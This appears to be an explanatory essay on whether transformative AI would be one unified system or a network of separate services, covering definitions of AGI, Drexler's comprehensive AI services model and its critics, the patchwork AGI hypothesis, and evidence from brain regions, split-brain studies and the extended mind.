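# Does it matter whether transformative AI is one unified system or many loosely connected ones?

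## What does it mean for an AI system to be integrated?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, but definitions differ on, among other things, whether it must be a single system. Some require one unified system that has all the abilities at once. Others require only a level of performance or a size of effect on the world, whether it comes from one program or many. Integration is the degree to which the parts of a system share training, memory, control and goals. A system can be highly integrated in one of these respects and barely integrated in another, so the word "unified" is ambiguous unless the respect is specified.

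### From a model to a team of agents

Suppose a retail company wants a financial report every quarter. Somebody has to pull the sales figures from a database, reconcile them with the bank statements, work out the margins, and write a few pages on why profit rose or fell.

A *model* is a trained neural network, a large set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. A language model given sales figures, for example, will return a page of commentary, but on its own it does nothing more and keeps no record afterwards. A *tool* is a program, such as a database query or a spreadsheet calculation, that the model can call by producing a request in a fixed format. The *scaffold*, which some developers call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It holds the instructions, passes requests to the tools, feeds the results back and determines when the model runs again. An *agent*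 is a model combined with a scaffold that lets it pick a step, see the result and pick another. In a *multi-agent system*, several agents, often copies of one model with different instructions, divide the work and exchange messages or files. One might reconcile the accounts, another write the commentary, and another check the commentary against the numbers.

Three agents can lose information at the hand-offs that a single agent would keep. Suppose the reconciling agent notices that March sales include one bulk order that will not recur. If it passes on only a table of monthly totals, the writing agent will attribute the March jump to something else, perhaps the spring advertising, and the checking agent, working from the same table, will find nothing wrong. A single agent doing all three jobs would still have the bulk order in its working memory, unless the job had run so long that the detail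 had dropped out. A better hand-off template would also solve the problem, but only for the kinds of fact that someone thought to include.

Scaffolds are more important than they sound. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts agent scaffolding among four drivers of recent progress, alongside pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of data), reinforcement learning, and the computing power a model uses while answering. In forecasting, for example, AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that these are usually specialised systems with forecasting harnesses, built by start-ups, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail them by about six months. The specialised systems' lead is real but short-lived, and the comparison doesn't separate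 the effect of the harness from that of everything else the start-ups do differently.

### A definition that requires unity

The best-known attempt to write unity into a definition is a forecasting question. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, invited users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict when a "single unified software system" would pass four tests. It has to:

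- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner competition;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
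- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

*Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (Our World in Data, 2020) reproduces the full wording, which also explains "unified". The system must be "integrated enough" that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. The stated aim is less to require introspection than to exclude anything "cobbled together" from separate parts, each built for one kind of test. If a case is disputed, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

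A harder companion question has nearly the same clause. The copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, the assembly of a scale-model Ferrari from written instructions, a broad exam of expert knowledge, and interview-level programming problems.

The clause combines a condition on behaviour with a condition on construction. The first is that the system can explain an answer or report on a game, which a set of separate programs can also do. A language model connected to a separate game-playing program, and given that program's log, will describe the game fluently. Only the second condition, that the system not be cobbled together, rules out such a system, and nobody can tell from a system's answers how it was built.

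The construction condition also has a loophole, which came up in January 2026 in an argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) had cited forecasts of this kind as evidence of a 10% chance of AGI within the year. A commenter, fergusq, objected that most of the tests are narrow tasks, so passing them implies nothing about other tasks. Colbourn answered that a single unified system has to pass all four tests, and that any such system would be general enough to do much else. Fergusq replied that the wording doesn't forbid training for the tests. Somebody could fine-tune an existing model such as GPT-5 (train it further) on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same weights would handle everything, with no separate sub-systems, and the model could talk about its reasoning as the clause requires, but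 it might be worse than before at everything unlike the tests.

Colbourn conceded the point, adding that nobody seemed to be doing this. fergusq is right about the wording: shared weights do not guarantee broad ability, so a system can be unified without being general. But Colbourn's observation also holds, since developers have had better reasons to build broad models than to meet a forecasting question's criteria on a technicality. They did not discuss whether unity is *necessary* for broad ability.

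The questions' exact terms may already be affecting the forecasts. Around the end of October 2025, the estimates were 17 October 2027 for the weaker question and June 2033 for the harder one. A list that Metaculus published in 2026 gives 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The estimate for the harder milestone became two and a half years earlier, and the estimate for the easier one six weeks earlier. A date that is already close has less room to move, but a lack of AI ability seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is one obvious obstacle. The requirement that the system be unified may be another. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader gave the "unified system" requirement, together with *Montezuma's Revenge*, as the reason for betting against, though this is only one person's bet.

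### Definitions by result

Other definitions avoid the problem by not specifying how the system is built. The most influential is that of *transformative AI*. *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, which Karnofsky wrote in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky intended the term to be more inclusive than AGI, so that it would cover systems that lack many human abilities. The longer version of the definition, part of which is reprinted in LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, even counts surveillance technology or autonomous weapons if they become the main driver of such a transition, so a swarm of drones with no general ability could qualify.

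In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, Cotra describes transformative AI as "either one system or a collection of systems" that accelerates economic growth tenfold. That figure is modeled on the industrial revolution, since growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before it to roughly 1% after.

Definitions of transformative AI that leave open how it is built are vague about the threshold for counting as transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that Karnofsky's examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, do not establish what it would take for such advances to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra's growth figure is more precise, but nobody can check whether AI has met it until the growth has happened.

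Surveys of AI researchers also use a standard based on results, but one tied more directly to the work machines can do. AI Impacts, the group behind the largest of these surveys, defines *high-level machine intelligence* as the point at which "unaided machines" can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Unaided" rules out help from humans but not from other machines, and the plural "machines" allows a different machine for each task. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes the experts as estimating when it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations, which concerns the range of tasks machines can do and not whether those machines form one system.

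OpenAI's definition of AGI also uses a plural, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in a January 2026 piece in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter that Cotra edits. This defines AGI by results, but people still disagree about whether those results have been achieved. In the same piece, Cotra rejects the writer Dean Ball's claim that the model Claude Opus 4.5 already met the standard, and calls for clearer milestones.

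One recent definition falls between the two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI for its expert panel as a commercially available "system", in the singular, but the criteria are performance and running cost. The system must outdo a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date for broad agreement that such a system exists is 2050, some twenty years later than Metaculus users expect their harder question to resolve. Because different people answered and this definition sets a much higher bar, the gap is weak evidence about the effect of unity itself, though it does show how much the rest of a definition matters.

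### Four dimensions

"Unified" can refer to four properties. *Shared training* means that the parts have the same weights, or that developers adjusted them together to improve the final result (end-to-end training). In the company's case, a poor report would then lead to changes in the reconciling part as well as the writing part. *Shared memory* means that what one part finds out is available to the others without anybody passing it on. *Shared control* means that one process determines what happens next. *Shared goals* means that the parts work towards the same end, even where their instructions do not spell it out.

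Familiar systems score very differently on the four.

| System | Training | Memory | Control | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language model in one conversation | One set of weights | The whole conversation | One process | One set of instructions |
| The same model in a million separate conversations | One set of weights | Usually none in common | None in common | Same trained tendencies, different instructions |
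| Copies of a model under a lead agent | One set of weights | Files and messages only | The lead agent assigns work | One assignment, cut into parts |
| A speech translator with separately trained recogniser, translator and voice | Separate | Only the text that passes along the chain | A fixed program | A separate training objective for each part |
| A firm's AI tools from several vendors | Separate | Whatever staff copy across | Employees | Whatever employees want at the time |

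A model holding a million separate conversations is hard to classify. It is fully unified by training, because every conversation uses the same weights, but the conversations share no memory or control. Someone worried about an AI that pursues one aim everywhere will care about the shared weights, while someone who wants a year-long project finished will care far more about the missing memory.

### Modules, services and collectives

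Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* distinguishes three arrangements. The first is a single AGI made of modules that developers train end to end. The second is Eric Drexler's model, a set of interlinked AI services that complete tasks together. The third is a collective AGI, made up of many agents that are each generally intelligent and cooperate roughly as people do. Modules and services are specialised, whereas the members of a collective resemble one another and may begin as identical copies. They can swap roles, and each might have large-scale goals of its own. They cooperate because it suits their individual incentives, rather than because they were centrally trained on a single objective.

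Today's teams of copied models don't fit neatly into any of these categories. They resemble a collective because every member is broadly capable and can take any role. But they often cooperate because they follow the scaffold's instructions, which is closer to how services fit together.

Ngo expects a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility. End-to-end training fits a system's modules closely to one another. Ngo argues that this is why a human with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together. A collective lacks that close fit but can reorganise itself more easily, just as people can change how they run a meeting more easily than how their brains work. The claim about the double-sized brain is an intuition rather than a finding. One reader replied that the internal structure of software, unlike that of brains, could turn out to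 be easy to modify.

The same reader doubted that the line between one AI and several marks a real boundary, and suggested two ways to make it more precise. The first is to imagine cutting every cable between two groups of computers. If both sides would go on optimising for something, there were two agents. The second is to grade how much two AIs have in common on a nine-step scale, which runs from bit-for-bit identity to networks with different architectures. The steps in between include, in order, copies that share a past memory, copies that share only their weights, and networks with a common ancestor in training. This scale treats unity as a matter of degree, though it covers only training and memory.

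Nick Bostrom treats integration as a matter of degree in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book from which Ngo takes the word "collective". Bostrom describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind, and it can be loosely or tightly integrated. If integrated tightly enough, it might become a single unified intellect.

There is disagreement about what tighter integration adds. On one view, it is only a convenience. Separate services, each delivering a bounded result for a given task, could together do whatever a unified agent does. General ability may even appear first in a network of agents that are not general individually, a hypothesis known as patchwork AGI. On the opposing view, integration provides things that better interfaces between the parts cannot: learning that carries over between tasks, goals that stay the same across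 situations, and the ability to finish long tasks. If the first view is right, a loosely coupled system with good interfaces and an equal computing budget should match a unified agent on any job. If the second is right, it should fall behind however good its interfaces are, and fall further behind as jobs get longer and their parts depend more on one another.

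## Why might separate AI services do whatever a single agent could?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report of some 200 pages by Eric Drexler for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes the fullest case that a loosely coupled system could match a unified agent. Much of the writing on superintelligence at the time assumed a single program that rewrites itself, becomes far more capable than its makers and acts on the world in pursuit of its own goals. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thought somebody might well build such a program, but that it would have little special to offer because a large enough collection of services could already do everything useful that it did.

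A service, in his sense, has a task that is bounded in its result, time and resources, but what the system knows doesn't have to be bounded. A translation system, one of his main examples, might get better with every book of history or chemistry in its training data, and its job would still be over once it had produced the translated text.

### From research tasks to general ability

In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler starts from how people make AI. AI systems come from research and development, which he describes as "a bunch of tasks to automate". Automating those tasks makes the technology improve faster, which leads to what he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a set of services that together cover practically any task.

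The longer report gives the middle step as a deduction:

1. Advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that AI does not yet do are human tasks.
3. Therefore advances in AI will automate and speed up all of AI research.

Drexler assumes the first premise without proving it, but anyone who expects AGI already expects machines to take over every human task. The deduction doesn't settle whether a *separate* system can take over each task. Drexler argues that one can because the work divides into loosely coupled jobs, such as inventing a training algorithm, writing a benchmark, searching for a better network design and laying out a chip. None of these jobs requires a worker who can do all the others. By 2019 software was already tuning training settings and finding improved network designs, although people still had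 to define the options it searched.

Drexler connects automated research to general intelligence by defining general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. When a person develops a new skill, the learner is the one who gains it, but a software system can build and train another system without changing itself. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. Drexler points out that AI developers routinely separate these two abilities when they train a system and then release a fixed version that performs the task and learns nothing more.

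Suppose an engineering firm wants to check old bridge drawings against current safety rules, and no existing AI service can do it. One service interprets the request and asks the firm about anything unclear. Others propose a design for a new system, train it, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Each of these jobs is bounded, but together they add a bridge-checking service to the collection. If the same process works for any request, the collection is general even though no single service is.

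Drexler says that the "C" (comprehensive) in CAIS is in effect the "G" (general) in AGI, so anyone who expects an agent to offer more than comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible or coherent. This is true by definition, because if the services cover every task, no agent can cover more. The serious objections are about whether people can build such a set of services and whether it would work as well as an agent for the same money.

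### Finding the right service

A collection of thousands of services also needs some way of matching each task to the right one. Drexler suggests representing both tasks and services as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and training the representation so that a service lies close to the tasks it does well. One common measure of closeness between a task *t* and a service *s* is the cosine similarity:

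cos(*t*, *s*) = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and, in a space with many dimensions, close to 0 when they are picked at random. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. A task that no service covers goes to a slower and more expensive service that builds a new one for it. If that fails, the task goes to a still broader research service.

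The look-up takes little compute. Drexler cites an algorithm that the retailer Alibaba already used to recommend products. It could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor. But a look-up finds a service for a single task that somebody has already stated, and doesn't divide a large job into such tasks.

Drexler cites a 2017 translation model as evidence that AI systems can learn to divide labour for themselves. A managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few small networks, chosen from a pool of thousands, and during training these "experts" learned to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning. But the experts and the manager were modules trained together inside one model, so the result is better evidence for specialisation than for building the specialists separately.

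### Accelerating progress without a self-improving agent

Drexler believes that automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's term for a feedback loop in which machines design ever better machines. In Drexler's version, the loop involves many systems. A better training algorithm improves the service that designs chips, better chips allow more experiments, and those experiments lead to a better training algorithm. Each round yields more progress per hour of human work, and Drexler sees no obvious limit to this. No system in the loop improves itself, just as today's AI researchers advance their field without modifying their own brains.

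Drexler also argues that a self-improving agent would be harder to build than the loop. The agent's self-improvement would amount to automated research and development, so its makers would need all the same functions and would then have to combine them in one autonomous system. He thinks this would hide the complexity without reducing it. A system that learned only from its own experience would have no advantage either, because a central developer can pool the experience of a whole fleet of self-driving cars and send every car the improved software. Drexler therefore sees agents as possible products of an automated research industry, which doesn't need them in order to run.

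### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2. Four years later, with GPT-4 in use, Drexler reviewed the report chapter by chapter and judged that its abstract model fitted reality quite well. Developers were already automating part of AI research by using language models to generate training data for other language models, and models still performed tasks without learning from them. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than a set of task-focused ones.

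He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he revised this view because a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers could then adapt it to a particular role with some further training or just a prompt, so he concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He also accepted that the broad ability of a single language model "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his claim about complexity, and that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought.

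This is a larger concession than his overall verdict suggests. The 2019 argument divided the work into separate tasks and assigned them to largely separate systems. With language models, the tasks remained separate, but one set of weights now did most of them. This is why people who later argued over Drexler's record tended to talk past each other. A defender, thinking of control and goals, said that each copy of GPT-4 is a bounded service that doesn't plot with the others. A critic, thinking of shared training, replied that millions of copies are millions of AIs only in a trivial sense.

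AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. It took over this work piece by piece, as Drexler expected. But he imagined a different specialized system for each task, and general models working as agents now do much of the work.

### Patchwork AGI

Developers build Drexler's services on purpose. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025, revised 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues consider how general ability might appear without anyone planning it. They credit Drexler with the precedent for their patchwork AGI hypothesis, in which a group of agents with complementary skills has a general ability that no single agent has. They present this as a possibility that safety researchers have neglected, and support it with economic reasoning and examples rather than an experiment.

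An agent in the network would pass each task it receives to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools. If none is good enough, the agents would break the task up, restate it or work on it jointly. This would let the group get round the limits of any single member, such as a short working memory or a lack of access to some database. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report, which they say a group of agents can produce but no single member can. Agent A coordinates the work and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyse the trend, and Agent A writes up the results.

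In the example, B, C and D mostly contribute access to a search engine, a document parser and a place to run code. A single capable agent with all three tools could write the same report, so the example shows less than it seems to. The paper's other reason for expecting a patchwork has also weakened. It describes individual models as patchy, able to reason at the level of a PhD and then fail at something trivial, and most of them as unable to complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single agents improve, less time remains in which a group could be general while its members are not.

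The cost argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on single models being weak. Frontier models are expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents and the software that routes work between them. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that AGI might be a mature economy of agents, more a "state of affairs" than an entity.

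Whether specialists stay worthwhile depends on the cost of handing work to them as well as on their price. Suppose a general model costs 10 cents per document and a specialist costs 2. The specialist is the better buy as long as routing the document, checking the result and repairing mistakes cost less than 8 cents. If the general model's price falls to 3 cents, that margin shrinks to 1 cent, and a single misunderstanding in a hundred documents could wipe it out. One counterargument is that specialists may remain slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper, but the hand-off could cost more than this small saving.

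Tomašev and colleagues attach great importance to communication protocols, which help separate agents combine their skills. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives models a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google Cloud's Agent2Agent does the same for agents that pass work to one another. These standards let an agent discover and use a skill elsewhere in the network without somebody having to write custom software for every connection. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these protocols may drive general ability as much as improvements in the agents do. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if the cost falls almost to zero, it could become complex faster than anybody can build safeguards for it.

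A network of agents could become a patchwork AGI gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if somebody introduces a better orchestrator. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the network has an agent for each step that can do it perfectly, and one badly assigned step ruins the whole job. An orchestrator that picks the right agent 90% of the time will complete about 12% of such jobs, while one that picks correctly 99% of the time will complete about 82%. The better orchestrator makes the network fairly dependable without any improvement in the agents themselves. Real networks can catch and repair some mistakes, which would make the jump smaller.

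The agents may not need a central orchestrator, since they could borrow or buy skills from each other directly. Some members could be people, such as specialists hired to answer a narrow question or do a physical errand. The authors would still count this as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

People could fail to notice that a patchwork AGI had arrived, because there would be no single product to test. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would also track the hardest tasks the best groups can do, and watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

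### Would services fall short?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a critique of Drexler's services model, Richard Ngo gives the writing of the essay itself as an example of work that can't be divided among services. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from several conversations with Drexler, reading and general background knowledge, and which kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how several services could share the job of understanding an idea, or, if one service did all the understanding, how it would work with the one that wrote the essay. The quarterly report had a milder form of this problem because the reconciling agent only had to mention one bulk order, whereas no list of facts would be enough to convey Ngo's impression of Drexler's ideas.

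Ngo objects to parts whose roles and connections people have to specify, or at least understand, not to parts in general. He argues that people don't know what the best internal representations look like, so a system that learns its own division of labour will outperform one that follows a human plan. Drexler's argument requires every service to perform a known task. If any part that does some useful computation counted as a service, the term would exclude nothing, and even each lobe of the brain would qualify.

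If Ngo is right, services cannot match an agent on work of this kind, at least not at a competitive cost. Language models have weakened this objection but not removed it. One model can now write a long memo about an idea for another to read and work from, which conveys far more than any interface a programmer would have specified in 2019. But a model that can do this is no longer a narrow component. Ngo anticipated this difficulty, arguing that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

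Choosing the subtasks for a job may be as hard as doing them. To combine services for an unfamiliar job, an overseer needs a broad understanding of the world, and it has to follow the plan for as long as the job lasts. Ngo suspects that a system trained to do this would be close to the agent that Drexler wanted to do without. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report, replied that a system can have broad understanding and still do a bounded task, such as translation. He also proposed dividing the overseer into a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and a plan executor, which takes a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Each does a bounded task, but together they can pursue a job of any length. Ngo had expected a similar answer from Drexler, and said the real disagreement would then be over how well the divided overseer competes with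 an undivided one.

Even if this objection is right, a system of separate parts could do everything. But not every part could be limited, so the objection also bears on the patchwork hypothesis. In the financial example, Agent A has to know what a good analysis contains, who can supply each piece and whether the pieces fit together. It would be hard to say that an agent that could do this in every field lacked general ability. Removing the orchestrator avoids this problem, but the other agents then have to make the same judgements between them.

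### Services first, agents later

Shah's own main objection is that systems trained end to end eventually outperform assemblies of hand-designed parts. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and he expected the same of AI in general. Two years later he argued more carefully that, for any task, an end-to-end system does better once data, model size and computing power pass some threshold, at least on cases like those in its training. Below that threshold, which is higher for harder tasks, a structured system does better. At any given time, people therefore use structured systems for the most complex tasks. As resources grow, end-to-end systems replace them on those tasks, and people build new structured systems for harder ones. Shah expected this to continue until AI reached about human level or a little beyond.

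On this account, services could do any particular job well and could be the first to do the hardest jobs, but they wouldn't remain the best way to do them. They could still be transformative, because a system that can automate most work changes the world even if a better design replaces it five years later.

Drexler had already argued that end-to-end training makes little sense for a system that does everything, because a machine that both drives and makes witty conversation has many different inputs, outputs and measures of success. He added that some knowledge is best learned outside the task. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a self-driving car would benefit from a model of human behaviour that it didn't learn from driving. The success of language models weakens part of this argument. They learn chemistry, law and conversation through a single training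 objective, predicting the next word, and their training text covers playgrounds as well as roads.

In later correspondence with Shah, Drexler argued that services could be connected in the same ways as skills inside a single agent. They could exchange vectors instead of text, and developers could train services together if they often work together. He expected that few direct links between skills as different as organic chemistry and ancient Greek would be worth having. Shah thought such links seem sparse only because human minds are limited. One reader of the exchange suggested connecting the inner layers of a network that plays *Mario* to those of one that translates Greek, to test whether training strengthens the connections. But services that train together and exchange vectors are no longer loosely coupled, so Drexler can defend their performance this way only by giving up part of what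 made them separate.

Several other objections don't dispute what services could do, but predict that agents will come later. Ngo found it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. But many services would need the same underlying faculties, so merging them would be more efficient, and a merged system that picked up new tasks quickly would need less retraining. Firms would also have their own reasons to combine their tools. Ngo expects unified agents to overtake the services eventually, because agents would have a more efficient internal structure and a stronger drive to improve themselves.

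Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, thought the interval between capable services and an agent might be very short. If the services exist, somebody can connect a planner to an executor, give the pair access to everything else and have an agent almost at once. This objection depends on Drexler being largely right about what services can do, because the agent is easy to assemble only if the services are capable. Drexler also thought that people would probably build AGI agents unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many want to, but he denied that the agents would add much.

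These predictions reflect a disagreement about which precedent to use. Ngo argued that AGI will probably resemble humans, individuals who pursue open-ended goals, because our species is the only known general intelligence. Shah gave more weight to how past technologies developed, through research on one task after another. Ngo replied that no past technology could do everything people do, so evolution is the closest comparison available.

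## What do brain regions, human tools and human groups show?

Ngo argued that people are the closest precedent for general AI, but a defender of services can also appeal to that precedent. The human brain has specialised regions, and people use calculators and diaries and leave most problems to others who know more about them. Human intelligence might already be a collection of loosely connected parts, in which case there would be little reason to require more unity of a machine. But brain regions share far more training, memory and control than a person shares with a calculator or a colleague, so the analogy has to be tested separately for brain regions, tools and groups.

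### Specialised regions and a shared network

In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had seemed to understand speech but could say little except the syllable "tan". He found damage in the left frontal lobe. Later work confirmed that the left hemisphere controls speech in most people, while the right is better at recognising familiar faces. Damage to one region can remove one ability and leave others nearly intact, as would the failure of one AI service in a large collection.

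The oldest evidence for integration comes from test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even on tests as different as defining words and completing visual patterns. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that all such tests draw partly on one general factor, *g*. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *j* is

*x*ⱼ = λⱼ*g* + *s*ⱼ

where *s*ⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that test and λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on *g*. If scores and *g* are on a standard scale and the peculiar parts are unrelated, two tests *j* and *k* will correlate at λⱼλₖ. With λ at 0.7 for every test, each pair correlates at 0.49 and *g* accounts for 49% of the differences between people. Psychologists typically find 40 to 50%.

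The equation doesn't explain what *g* is. It could be a single ability, as Spearman thought. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a rival "sampling" model, in which scores correlate because any two tests happen to share some basic processes. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* sets out to test a newer theory, which attributes the correlations mainly to a few general processes, such as updating what one has in mind, that limit performance on many tasks. In another theory, mutualism, abilities help each other grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* compared mutualism with two other accounts in 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. As mutualism predicts, those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa.

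So *g* is weaker evidence for integration than it appears, because it describes differences between people rather than connections inside one brain. Separate AI services would also produce a *g* factor across companies if richer companies bought better versions of every service. The mutualism result is more relevant because it suggests that learning in one area helps with another, a kind of transfer that separately trained services would lack.

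Brain scans provide more direct evidence. The *multiple-demand network*, named by the neuroscientist John Duncan, is a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active in almost any difficult task, such as remembering a list, switching between rules or solving an unfamiliar problem. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* ranks this among the most stable findings of human brain imaging. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* describes a map, based on 449 people, that divides each hemisphere into 180 regions. Ten regions in each hemisphere responded most strongly to all three kinds of demand compared. These regions are scattered widely across the cortex, but their activity is closely linked even when a person is resting.

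A region could be active during hard thinking without contributing to it, but studying people with brain damage can help show whether it contributes. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* reports that the more damage people have in the general-purpose network, the worse they do at solving novel problems, while damage to nearby language regions doesn't predict that loss. The general-purpose network is therefore a specialised part itself, and its speciality seems to be organising the others.

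*Binet's Error* explains how, in Duncan's account, the frontal regions set up a hierarchy of goals, keep them active and check ongoing work against them. In one of Duncan's tests, people watch pairs of letters and digits flash past, report only the letters on one side, and switch sides when a cue appears. Patients with frontal damage may understand and remember these instructions but still fail to follow them, which Duncan calls goal neglect. The network resembles the overseer that Ngo thought a collection of services would need, rather than a narrow component.

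### What happens when surgeons divide the brain

The corpus callosum is the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have cut it in a small number of people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested these split-brain patients by showing them pictures on one side of a screen. Each half of the visual field goes to the opposite hemisphere, so a picture on the left reaches the right hemisphere, which usually cannot speak.

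Patients typically said they had seen nothing on the left, and then picked out the matching object with the left hand. One patient, Joe, saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't explain the drawing. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews these experiments and the many later results that complicate them. Most patients can't tell whether a picture on the left matches one on the right, although they can easily compare two pictures on the same side. However, when something appears anywhere in the visual field, every patient tested so far can report that it appeared and where, by speaking or with either hand. Patients can also judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended.

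In experiments that Yair Pinto and colleagues published in 2017, a patient had divided perception but unified control over his responses. He matched pictures to one another better when they appeared on the left, and pictures to words better when they appeared on the right, but it made no difference whether he answered aloud, with his left hand or with his right.

Researchers disagree about why so much unity survives. Pinto and others credit connections deeper in the brain, which surgeons leave intact. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz emphasise cross-cueing, in which a tiny movement of the eyes or face, started by one hemisphere, gives the other a hint. Researchers also disagree about whether a split brain contains one mind or two. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues argue that automatic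 processes are split while conscious ones stay unified. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides, concluded that there was not enough evidence to settle the question.

Joe also played a guessing game in which he saw a digit on the left, guessed aloud, and pointed up or down with his left hand until he said the right number. With ten possible digits, this takes at most four well-chosen guesses. Such a narrow channel works well when there are only a few options and both sides know them in advance, but it would not work for conveying an unfamiliar face. Loosely coupled AI systems may likewise pass on a category or a location easily but lose details that nobody listed beforehand.

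The operation doesn't turn one brain into two independent systems, though. The hemispheres developed together for years before it, and they still share a body and many connections. In AI terms, they keep their shared training and most of their shared control but lose part of their shared memory.

Overall, the brain supports the case for integration. Its specialised parts are consistent with that case, because the single AGI that Ngo described would also be made of modules. The brain's parts also develop together, exchange huge amounts of information and depend on a general network to organise them. This doesn't prove that a machine needs the same design, because an engineer can add a new model to an existing system in an afternoon, while evolution had no way to add a ready-made language region to an existing brain.

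### Notebooks and navigation teams

Tools fit the services model better, because they are developed separately from the people who use them. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what biological memory does for Inga. They also argued that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

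They didn't extend this to every tool. Otto always has the notebook with him, finds what he needs in it quickly, trusts it automatically and wrote its contents down because he believed them. An encyclopedia in a distant library wouldn't meet these conditions. So integration matters even on their view, because a tool becomes part of the mind only when the connection to it is very good. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that even a perfect connection wouldn't make the notebook part of the mind, only something the mind uses.

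The AI question doesn't depend on who is right about the word "mind". Otto gets to the museum either way, which shows that memory can sit outside the system that reasons, with written text as the only link. Scaffolds give language models much the same kind of memory by letting them save notes in files. The weakness is that anything nobody writes down is lost, as the bulk order was in the quarterly report. Inga, by contrast, may recall that the museum was crowded on her last visit, even if she never decided to memorise it.

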